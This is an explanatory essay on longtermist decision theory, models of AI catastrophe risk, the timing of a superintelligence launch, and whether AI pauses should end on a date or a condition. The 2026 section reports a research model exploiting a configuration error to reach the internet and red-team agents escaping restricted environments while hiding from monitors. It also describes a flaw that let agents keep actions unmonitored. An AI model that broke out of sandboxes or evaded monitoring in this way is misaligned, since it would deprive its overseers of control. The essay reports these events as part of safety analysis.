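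The proof uses a version of the logic game with coin tosses that the planner can win either almost always or almost never. The planner must repeat the variables' values while the process checks whether they meet the conditions, and it might give false values to pass. To discourage this, the process stores the value of one variable without revealing which. If the planner is caught misstating that variable, it earns nothing in any later round. With a suitable choice of game, 100 variables and 10,000 rounds, the best total is above 9,990 if the game is winnable and below 210 if it is not. Even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 40 would distinguish the two cases.

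*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives a similar result for absolute errors, but the required precision increases exponentially with the size of the game. With 100 variables, the algorithm has to detect a difference of about 10⁻¹⁵. A difference that small would hardly matter to someone choosing between two interventions, so Lusena and colleagues' theorem is the more serious obstacle.

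Blee-Goldman cites two other theorems from their paper. The first is about *stationary* policies, which respond only to the latest signal. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a good approximation of the best stationary policy's value. The second is about a planner who receives no signals and maximises the long-run average reward. In that case no algorithm, however slow, can approximate the best value. But a long-run average gives no weight to any finite period, so the first trillion years would count only through their effects on what came later. That is a poor description of what longtermists value.

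Neither theorem is about comparing two plans that someone has already written down. Lusena and colleagues note that the value of a given stationary policy can be calculated in polynomial time, and that a policy with a fixed amount of memory is a stationary policy in a larger model. Two fully specified plans of this kind are therefore easy to rank if the model lists all its states. The difficulty arises because Blee-Goldman defines an intervention's value by the best possible continuation. Predicting what will probably happen after an intervention requires a forecast of what later decision-makers will do, which may be far from optimal.

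Lusena and colleagues also stress that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many problems. Exact algorithms for an infinite horizon may never halt, but a user can check when the current policy is within a chosen distance of the optimum and stop there, which closes the certification gap for that problem. They also mention that the chance of reaching a goal can be approximated efficiently when only a limited number of states look alike to the planner. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) computes lower bounds on undiscounted expected total rewards by exploring a finite part of the infinite set of possible beliefs. This gives the bound a planner needs for A, but not the bound it needs for B.

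A longtermist can therefore fairly reply that worst cases are weak evidence about the problem at hand. But this reply does not establish any ranking, which still requires finding bounds for the particular interventions in a model that describes the world well enough.

### Kinney's argument about probabilities

In 2022, David Kinney argued that longtermism may fail to guide action because working out the probability of a distant catastrophe can take too long. Blee-Goldman builds on this argument, which is why he gives his imagined longtermist perfect probabilities.

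Kinney represents a theory of the world as a *belief network*, a set of propositions and the probability of each one given those that directly affect it. He cites Cooper's proof that it is NP-hard to tell whether a given proposition has any chance of being true. A belief network can represent the randomly filled Sudoku that served as a counterexample to Nayebi's test, with "the grid is correct" as its final proposition. According to Kinney, longtermists should make sacrifices to guard against a terrible enough event if and only if it is possible. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always determine whether it is.

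Ignoring catastrophes below some minimum probability leaves the problem NP-hard for any minimum below 50%, as Kinney points out and the Sudoku network shows. Suppose an alarm always sounds if the grid is correct, and otherwise sounds 10% of the time. The probability that it sounds is above 10% exactly when the puzzle has a solution. But with 50 empty squares and a single solution, that probability exceeds 10% by less than 10⁻⁴⁷. As with the discounted ranking problem, the hard part here is detecting a difference too small to matter.

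Kinney reports that simulation can efficiently approximate probabilities when there are no observations to take into account. With observations, no efficient method works for every network. One simple approach discards every simulated history that does not match the observations, but if the observations are unusual, it discards almost every run. A later method is efficient for networks in which nothing is certain or impossible, but precise estimates still take a long time. In Kinney's example, an estimate with an error of 0.05 takes a minute, while reducing the error to 0.0001 takes 174 days.

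One commenter objected that forecasters don't use models they cannot compute, so what matters is whether the simpler models they do use predict well. Another compared forecasting AI-caused extinction to forecasting an election, which also groups a vast number of detailed outcomes into a few. Kinney replied that people understand how votes produce a winner, but have no comparable understanding of advanced AI. He accepts forecasts of catastrophic climate change because well-supported models agree on them. So by the end, they disagreed about whether the evidence for the models is good enough, which we cannot determine using complexity theory.

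### What Greaves and MacAskill claim

Greaves and MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the near-best options have much larger expected benefits in the far future than in the near future. They measure these benefits relative to wasting the money, using the information available now. They do not claim to know the best policy for the whole future.

Their argument needs an upper bound on what money can achieve in the near future and a lower bound on what it can achieve in the far future. Comparing bounds in this way avoids the full certification gap. For the near future they use malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They admit they cannot rule out a better option, but say that even a much higher number of lives per $100 would make little difference.

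For the far future, they need only one intervention that does much better. They look for *persistent states*, conditions that last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is one, and permanent rule by a superintelligent AI could be another. If an action now changes the chance of entering a better persistent state instead of a worse one, its expected effects do not fade with time. This resembles Johnston's picture of a short unstable period followed by stability.

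The table shows their estimates of the benefit per $100, expressed as an equivalent number of lives saved, for three estimates of how many people the future will contain:

| Intervention | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extinction from pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing the risk from superintelligent AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

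With the lowest estimate, only the spending on AI beats the nets. The figure for AI is based on the assumptions that there is at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would prevent at least one in a hundred such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of this work. AI spending beats nets by a factor of 4,000, so its advantage would vanish if the $1 billion prevented only one catastrophe in 400,000. Doubt about these assumptions is a stronger objection than undecidability, because the ranking depends directly on them.

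Greaves and MacAskill also point out that society could fund research into better interventions, or save money until it finds one. Anyone who objects that the problem is intractable would therefore have to show that nothing available now or later could noticeably improve the far future in expectation. Blee-Goldman replies that waiting to learn more does not help, since planning can be undecidable even with perfect knowledge. But he has shown this only for the general class of problems. Researchers may still find that a particular problem has a simple structure, or that one option is better by a wide margin.

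### The authority of expected value

The treatment of chronic illness illustrates Johnston's objection that these results would count against most realistic uses of expected value. Doctors also face a hidden state and no fixed end date, yet they compare treatments and often have good reasons for their choices.

Blee-Goldman regards malaria nets as a sensible cause with a short horizon. But nets also affect the far future, because the people they save have descendants and influence their societies. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately leave these effects out, and allow that distributing nets could be the best way to improve the far future, though they think this unlikely. If a ranking must include all later effects, nets are no easier to rank than asteroid detection. They seem easier because people usually stop counting effects after a few years or decades.

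Replacing expected value with a more cautious standard would not avoid the problem either. Latha and colleagues also consider *conditional value-at-risk*, roughly the average result in a chosen share of the worst cases. In their models, the threshold problem for this measure is undecidable with or without discounting.

A better reason to trust the case for nets more is that researchers can count deaths in places with and without nets, and correct their estimates if they are wrong. Nobody can observe how a decision made today affects the year 10,000 in time to correct it. This is a serious reason to give long-run estimates less authority, but it would apply even if every planning problem were easy to compute.

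Blee-Goldman recommends that longtermists state which policies they considered and which approximations they used, and say that a particular heuristic favours A rather than that A is better. Greaves and MacAskill already do part of this by publishing their assumptions and repeating the calculation with much smaller futures. Readers can see that, with the smallest future, the case depends entirely on the estimate for AI.

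## How do models of AI risk represent the end of the dangerous period?

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea that humanity is living through a *time of perils*, in which it can destroy itself and after which it may be much safer. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have stressed what this would mean for people who care about the far future.

The value of reducing a risk depends greatly on whether the danger is temporary. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year, and people could remove this risk for one century. If the risk then returns and lasts forever, humanity can expect another 1,100 years instead of 1,000. If the danger would have ended after that century anyway, and a million safe years would follow, removing it adds about 95,000 years on average.

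Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, report the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without a strong defence. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calls the idea plausible but speculative. He notes that most of the risks that worry people today were unimaginable a century ago, so even if those risks decline, new ones may replace them. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but perhaps not from engineered pathogens or hostile AI.

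Models of AI risk differ in what ends the dangerous period. Tarsney uses a fixed date. His model begins 1,000 years from now and assumes a constant rate of upheavals after that, because any time of perils would plausibly be mostly over by then. The length of the period is therefore an input, and the model does not explain why the danger ends. In other models, the end depends on technology, policy or a decision to launch an AI system.

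### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished *state risks* from *step risks*. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, so it grows with the time spent there. A step risk comes from making a change and disappears once the change is complete. A climber camped below an unstable cliff faces a state risk every night. Crossing a snow bridge to leave the camp is a step risk, and waiting for a hard frost might reduce it.

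The two kinds of risk can call for opposite policies. The climber should leave the cliff quickly but may want to delay the crossing. A world in which many people can engineer pathogens is in danger until it has good defences, while the first very powerful AI system might be dangerous mainly at the moment of launch. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model both kinds and call the second *transition risk*.

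### Moving faster through dangerous technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which only the level of technology, A, determines the danger. The *hazard rate* δ(A) is the annual rate at which catastrophes occur at that level. A graph of the hazard rate over time is the *hazard curve*, and the area under it is the *cumulative risk*. The probability of surviving until time t is

S(t) = exp(−cumulative risk up to t).

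For example, suppose technology passes through one stage with a hazard of 0.1% a year and another with 0.4%, each lasting 50 years, and that the hazard is negligible afterwards. The cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so humanity survives with probability e^(−0.25), or 78%. If technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years, so the cumulative risk halves and the probability of survival rises to 88%.

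People living through the faster version would see the hazard jump to 0.4% after 25 years instead of 50, and might conclude that the acceleration had made the world less safe. But stopping in the first stage would be worse in the long run, because a catastrophe would then be certain to happen eventually, as it is under Stall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk might be lower, but humanity would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

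In this model the hazard is always above zero, so there is no absorbing state of safety. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if the hazard falls fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century. The cumulative risk is about 0.14, and the probability of survival is 87%. Now suppose the hazard after t years is 0.1/(100 + t). It also starts at 0.1% and halves in the first century, but it falls more slowly after that. The cumulative risk grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain even though the hazard approaches zero. Comparing the hazard at the start and end of the first century would not distinguish the two cases.

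Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive the length of the dangerous period from how fast technology advances, but they assume that the hazard eventually falls. If it does not fall, catastrophe is certain and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. They conclude that in this model, speeding up all technology together either improves the chance of long-term survival or leaves it unchanged.

### Paying for safety

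To explain why the hazard might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. If A is the most that society could consume, and x is the fraction it does consume, the hazard rate is

δ = kA^α x^β,

where k, α and β are positive constants. With x fixed, better technology makes the world more dangerous. They also assume that β is greater than both α and 1. Because β exceeds α, a society that keeps its consumption constant and spends all further growth on safety can reduce the hazard.

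A poor society values extra consumption highly and has a less prosperous future to protect, so at first the planner sets x = 1 and the hazard rises. As society becomes richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner spends more on safety and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a similar curve for pollution.

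Even if a planner makes the best possible trade-off, the hazard may not fall fast enough to end the danger. The outcome depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling consumption divides the value of one more unit by 2^γ. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and humanity may survive forever. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow. If γ is below 1, it settles at a constant level above zero.

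In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation with γ = 1.5, economic growth of 2% a year and a present hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity survives with a probability of about 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress would raise that probability by 0.7 percentage points. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, but they chose some of the parameters to put the peak there and make the graph clear, so the date is not a forecast. With their formula and these parameters, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, taking about 170 years to halve. This time of perils would last for centuries, much longer than the short transition Johnston had in mind.

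The model gives an economic reason why the real hazard could fall, but the simulation does not show that it will. Thorstad criticised the version of the model in an earlier draft of the paper, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new version withstands his criticism.

### When acceleration does not help

The argument for acceleration can fail if protective measures improve with time rather than with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity survives with probability e^(−2), or about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the hazard falls too slowly to keep the cumulative risk finite, and catastrophe is certain. Accelerating AI while the institutions that regulate it develop at their usual speed could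 have a similar effect.

Faster progress can also fail to reduce step risks. Suppose the hazard depends on the speed of progress, and doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ. The world then spends half as long at each level of technology. If ζ = 1, it faces twice the annual hazard for half the time, so the total risk is unchanged. Acceleration raises the total risk if ζ is greater than 1 and lowers it if ζ is less than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner place a 2024 model of AI risk by the economist Charles Jones in the case ζ = 1. In that model, the total risk depends on how far AI advances but not on how fast, so stopping at some level can be the best policy.

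Acceleration is safer when a planner responds to faster progress by spending more on safety. Once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 when β = 2 and γ = 1.5. But this calculation assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases may do this, but protective equipment has to be bought separately for each laboratory.

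All these policy results assume that the planner balances consumption and safety optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse the results, and cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal. They still conclude that people who care only about survival should often welcome broad technological progress, and should favour safety measures that target particular dangers and barely slow growth. They add that this is no argument against strict regulation of risky technologies, because growth reduces risk in their model partly through such regulation.

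### Choosing when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models a decision-maker who chooses when the dangerous period ends by choosing when to launch a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people. In the basic model, the launch either kills everyone immediately or succeeds permanently, so the uncertainty about AI ends at launch. Mathematically, this is a *stopping problem*, in which the only decision at each moment is whether to stop (here, launching) or continue.

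The aim is to maximise the expected remaining years of life of people alive today. Bostrom assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, which corresponds to an annual death rate of m₀ = 1/40. After a successful launch, better medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them 1,400 years on average, so m₁ = 1/1400. If the only options were to launch immediately or never, launching would give people more years on average as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%.

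Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk. If it starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, a launch at time t gives each person an expected

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years of life. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it succeeds and the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), or immediately if it is already lower.

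This table combines the delays listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with the threshold from that formula:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 20% | at 50% | at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

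A short wait removes most of the risk when the risk falls quickly. When it falls very slowly, people die of other causes faster than the launch becomes safer. The longest delays occur when the starting risk is very high and falls slowly, but still fast enough to justify waiting.

In this model, setting a launch date is equivalent to setting a risk threshold, because the planner knows exactly how the risk will fall. If the planner is wrong about this, the two can lead to different launch times. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and the planner expects it to fall by 10% a year, but it actually falls by 1%. Launching on the planned date, after 9.4 years, carries a risk of 45.5%. Waiting for the planned threshold of 19% takes 98 years. If the planner had known the true rate, the model's best choice would have been to launch immediately.

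The best delay also depends on how people value their future years. In that case, with a 50% risk falling by 1% a year, discounting future years at 3% raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay is zero again. If extra years count for somewhat less the longer a person has lived, the best delay becomes 4.4 years.

Bostrom then separates the time before such a system exists from a pause between building and launching it. He expects safety research to speed up briefly once researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until it is built. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the following year, and more slowly after that. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth",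 is to move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down before using it.

### Testing before the launch

In the last version of Bostrom's model, the planner does not know how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%, and it fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy therefore makes the launch date depend on the test results.

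Bostrom treats the problem as a finite-horizon POMDP and solves it by backward induction in steps of 0.05 years. The cut-off has little effect on the solution if it is distant enough. With a death rate of 2.5% a year and a discount rate of 3%, anything that happens after a century of waiting counts for only about 0.4% of its full value.

In the scenario with the system five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, a system that keeps passing can launch sooner, so testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing improves the expected outcome in both scenarios by Bostrom's measure.

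These models calculate the length of the pause, but most of them take the time until the system exists as an input. They also assume that the planner will carry out the plan. Bostrom mentions two ways a launch could be delayed forever. People might decide "not today" each time the date arrives. Or each group in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, then be replaced before those decades are up by a new group with the same preference. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single actor or an international body controlled the launch.

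### Whose future counts

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. Bostrom had explicitly set them aside, but Haggstrom holds him responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first. Haggstrom also argues that most people would not accept a large risk of extinction for a chance to live a thousand years, and that Bostrom's measure of well-being ignores this preference. He criticises Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent, because he thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

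A small change to the model shows how much the first objection matters. Suppose the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of surviving until a successful launch, and other causes of extinction carry a risk of 0.1% a year. If the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 29 years, which gives humanity a 96% chance of surviving. The best delay for people alive today is eight months, because more of them would die of ordinary causes during a longer wait. Those deaths do not threaten the species, and launching after eight months lowers humanity's chance of surviving to about 81%.

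Bostrom's measure also counts a 90% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 90% of people, because the expected number of years is the same. Many people would see a moral difference between the two.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that the best date overall depends on important factors he did not cover. Haggstrom anticipated this defence and finds it too convenient, since policymakers may follow the paper's conclusions anyway. Their disagreement is largely about what a responsible analysis should include, and a better estimate of the rate of safety progress would not settle that.

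### Does safety last?

If Bostrom's launch succeeds, nothing can undo the success. Safety is absorbing by assumption. Casper, in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, asks what would make this true of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He looks at whoever controls such systems, which could be people, AI systems or both, and lists what has to hold for the danger to end:

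- They keep out anyone who would use the technology to cause a catastrophe.
- They try to bring about a good and lasting future.
- Nobody overthrows them, and they do not become corrupt.
- Their AI systems do what they intend.
- The world can respond to disasters and survive them.

Casper doubts that these conditions will be easy to meet. In 2022, five organisations released similar image generators within about seven months, so the first developer of a powerful system may struggle to exclude others. He cites the Republic of Venice, which lasted 1,100 years, as the longest-lasting continuous government in history. If each of the first four conditions had an independent 0.1% chance of failing every year, the first failure would come after about 250 years on average.

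Casper does not estimate how long the danger will last. He concludes that ending it is largely a problem of governance, and that technical alignment work covers only part of it. One commenter replied that any technology that makes destruction easier raises the same problem, so the solution may have little to do with AI. The commenter also thought that solving alignment would give the world an unknown amount of time before the next danger. Casper answered that many useful measures are specific to AI, but left open which kind of governance matters more.

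Even a small chance of losing safety can mean that reaching it only delays catastrophe. In the example with Fast and Careful, suppose each period of safety lasts 1,000 years on average before the same danger returns. Careful still reaches safety in 96% of dangerous periods, but catastrophe is now certain eventually under both policies. It comes after about 24,500 years on average under Careful and 9,050 under Fast, so Careful is still better.

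Tarsney builds this possibility into his estimate of what a longtermist project is worth. The project aims at what Greaves and MacAskill call a persistent state, such as the survival of civilisation. Two kinds of event can cancel the benefit. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the project saved, or another civilisation might have arisen even if the project had failed, in which case the project would make no difference from then on. If such events occur at a constant rate r, the chance that the project still matters after t years is e^(−rt). These events therefore have the same effect as a discount rate, like the storm that ends the search for the hiker.

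If the better state is worth the same amount every year, its total expected value is proportional to 1/r, where r is the rate of events that would end it. Making these events ten times rarer therefore makes the project ten times as valuable. If civilisation spreads through space at a constant speed, the number of stars it can use grows roughly as t³, so the total is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴ and the same change makes the project about ten thousand times as valuable. A modest disagreement about how long safety would last can therefore matter more than almost any disagreement about how soon it will arrive.

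Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong to someone who simply maximises expected value and accepts tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on those probabilities.

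## Should a pause or safeguard end on a date or on a condition?

Someone modeling AI risk can assume an end to the dangerous period, but people who propose a pause in AI development, or a safeguard that slows it down, have to specify when that measure ends. Some choose a date and others a condition, and the wording often leaves more open than it first appears to.

### How the main proposals end

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had just released. More than 30,000 people signed it. In October 2025, a second statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute published its text in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

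*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to implement such a ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and supervises those above 10²².

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by the political support they need and the time for safety work they would gain. Strong international cooperation could gain ten years (Plan A), and action by the US government could gain one to three (Plan B). A leading company acting alone could use only its own lead over competitors (Plan C). In Plan D, a small team inside a company gets a limited share of the company's computing power.

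Two proposals from 2026 specify a length or a year for a delay. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wrote a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction, in its announcement, *AI 2040*. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, with more than twenty colleagues, proposed building a pause into computer chips. Holliday explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that factories would stop making chips that can train new models and make chips that can only run existing ones.

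| Proposal | When the restriction ends | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter (Future of Life Institute) | After "at least 6 months" | Minimum time |
| 2025 statement (Future of Life Institute) | Not before scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in" | Two minimum conditions |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | When conditions "are no longer catastrophically dangerous" | Condition without a date |
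| Plans A to C (Greenblatt) | After 10 years, 1–3 years or 2–9 months | Time available |
| *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project) | In 2040 | Date |
| Chip-based pause (Nautilus) | After "maybe 10 years" | Approximate date |

The phrases "at least" and "not before" set only the earliest time at which a restriction may end. A government could keep the 2025 ban for decades after both conditions were met and still comply with the statement. Nine days after the date on the 2023 letter, the institute described its request as a pause "for 6 months" in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which turned the minimum into a fixed length. When the six months had passed, it published a call for regulation, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

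Greenblatt's lead times are different because competitors or politics can end them whether or not the safety work is done. A company with a nine-month lead cannot extend it to twelve by deciding that it isn't ready. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are real deadlines, so it can make sense to take more risk as they approach, as the planner with thirty years did by switching from Careful to Fast.

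### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In July, its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there were early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it wanted to take the time necessary to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. So the pause seems to have lasted as long as the work took, rather than ending on a date fixed beforehand. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued.

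Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival company, decided in the same month that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies applied the condition that safeguards must keep up with capabilities, and each judged for itself whether its models met it.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted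 environments, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used, restricted network access further, and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It reported no remaining route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

That was a real test and it found faults, but OpenAI chose it, ran it and decided that the result was good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company disclosed this on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had described other weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched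 every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also gives January as the earliest date.

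This is a date with an option to renew, because Amodei warned that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which he expected to make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and began moving more than 100 other employees. These reassignments matter more than the end date if the purpose of the delay is to meet a standard, because six weeks in which nobody works on the standard would achieve nothing.

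### Arguments for a date

The AI Futures Project's main reason for planning an end to a pause is that a treaty may not last. *Executive summary*, a summary of the scenario by the blogger hardlyworking1, cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which collapsed after thirty years. If a treaty on AI collapsed similarly, the race to superintelligence would restart at a time nobody had chosen. It would be better to build superintelligence earlier under good conditions than later in a chaotic race.

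The scenario's alternative is Plan S, a much longer stop. According to the same summary, people should prefer Plan S if they think the deal between the two countries is stable and that building more capable systems early in the deal would do little for safety. So the disagreement is partly about politics and partly about how researchers learn to make AI safe. Under the plan for 2040, economic output might still double every year during the slowdown, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors.

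A date is also easier to enforce than a judgement, because everyone can see whether it has come, while two governments may disagree for years about whether an AI system is safe. Holliday and his colleagues want to build the end date into the hardware, which would make it even harder to move. A government that changed its mind in year four would need new training chips before it could restart at full scale. How long that would take depends on how quickly factories could switch back. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more if others had dismantled the existing chips and the whole supply chain, but the chip-based pause would leave a working industry in place.

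The third argument is that people accept a limited sacrifice more readily than an open-ended one. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute stressed that its request did not cover all AI research or systems already on the market. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, the ten-year plan, and far higher when political will is weak, reaching 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes an effort. But Plan A may not be available, and Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which need little political support.

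A pause or safeguard that ends on a fixed date may end before the world is ready. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might still be too short. Experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, so any date is partly a guess.

A known end date also changes how people behave before it arrives. In Dal Bó's experiment, players cooperated less when they knew which round was the last, and governments that know when a treaty ends have a similar reason to prepare for the race afterwards. Those preparations can make the treaty less stable. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies this worry to the 2040 plan, under which companies keep accumulating computing power and publishing new algorithms, including some that the authorities forbid anyone to use. A country that broke the agreement could run the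 forbidden algorithms on the accumulated computing power and, in Forethought's view, might have superintelligence within a week. More companies and countries would become able to do this through the 2030s.

One commenter on the scenario preferred to restrict the supply of chips instead and let algorithms improve, and thought this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another wanted to penalise spreading new discoveries between researchers, because an efficient enough algorithm could make limits on large data centres useless. Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would also make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

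### Arguments for a condition

The main argument for a condition is that it refers to what people care about. The restriction can end early if alignment turns out to be easy and continue if it is hard. Scher and colleagues want world leaders to prepare for a long halt because leaders can always shorten it later. Amodei also prefers conditions to a plain limit on growth. His second essay on the subject, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, proposes principles for American legislation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he would rather the law forbid companies to train or release models above a given level of capability without matching safeguards than cap the computing power they use to improve AI.

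A condition can be impossible to meet. Scher and colleagues suggest ending their halt when, among other things, alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. But the halt also forbids building more capable systems, so researchers would have to earn that record on weaker ones. If success with weaker systems is poor evidence of success with stronger ones, a cautious expert could withhold agreement forever. *AI 2040* instead predicts that careful work on more capable systems will produce some of the missing evidence.

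A condition can also be too vague to settle an argument. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that supporters of the 2025 statement have polling in which 64% of people agreed with it and 5% supported the status quo. This is good evidence that the public has not yet accepted superintelligence, but it does not help decide what share would count as "strong public buy-in", which public has to agree, or whether the ban should return if opinion changes.

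Exact numbers avoid that problem but can become outdated as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² after about 4.2 years, and companies could then train it without permission or supervision under the same treaty. Scher and colleagues therefore also restrict research on algorithms and let a technical body adjust the thresholds. Because that body could also relax them, the treaty gives its governing council a veto.

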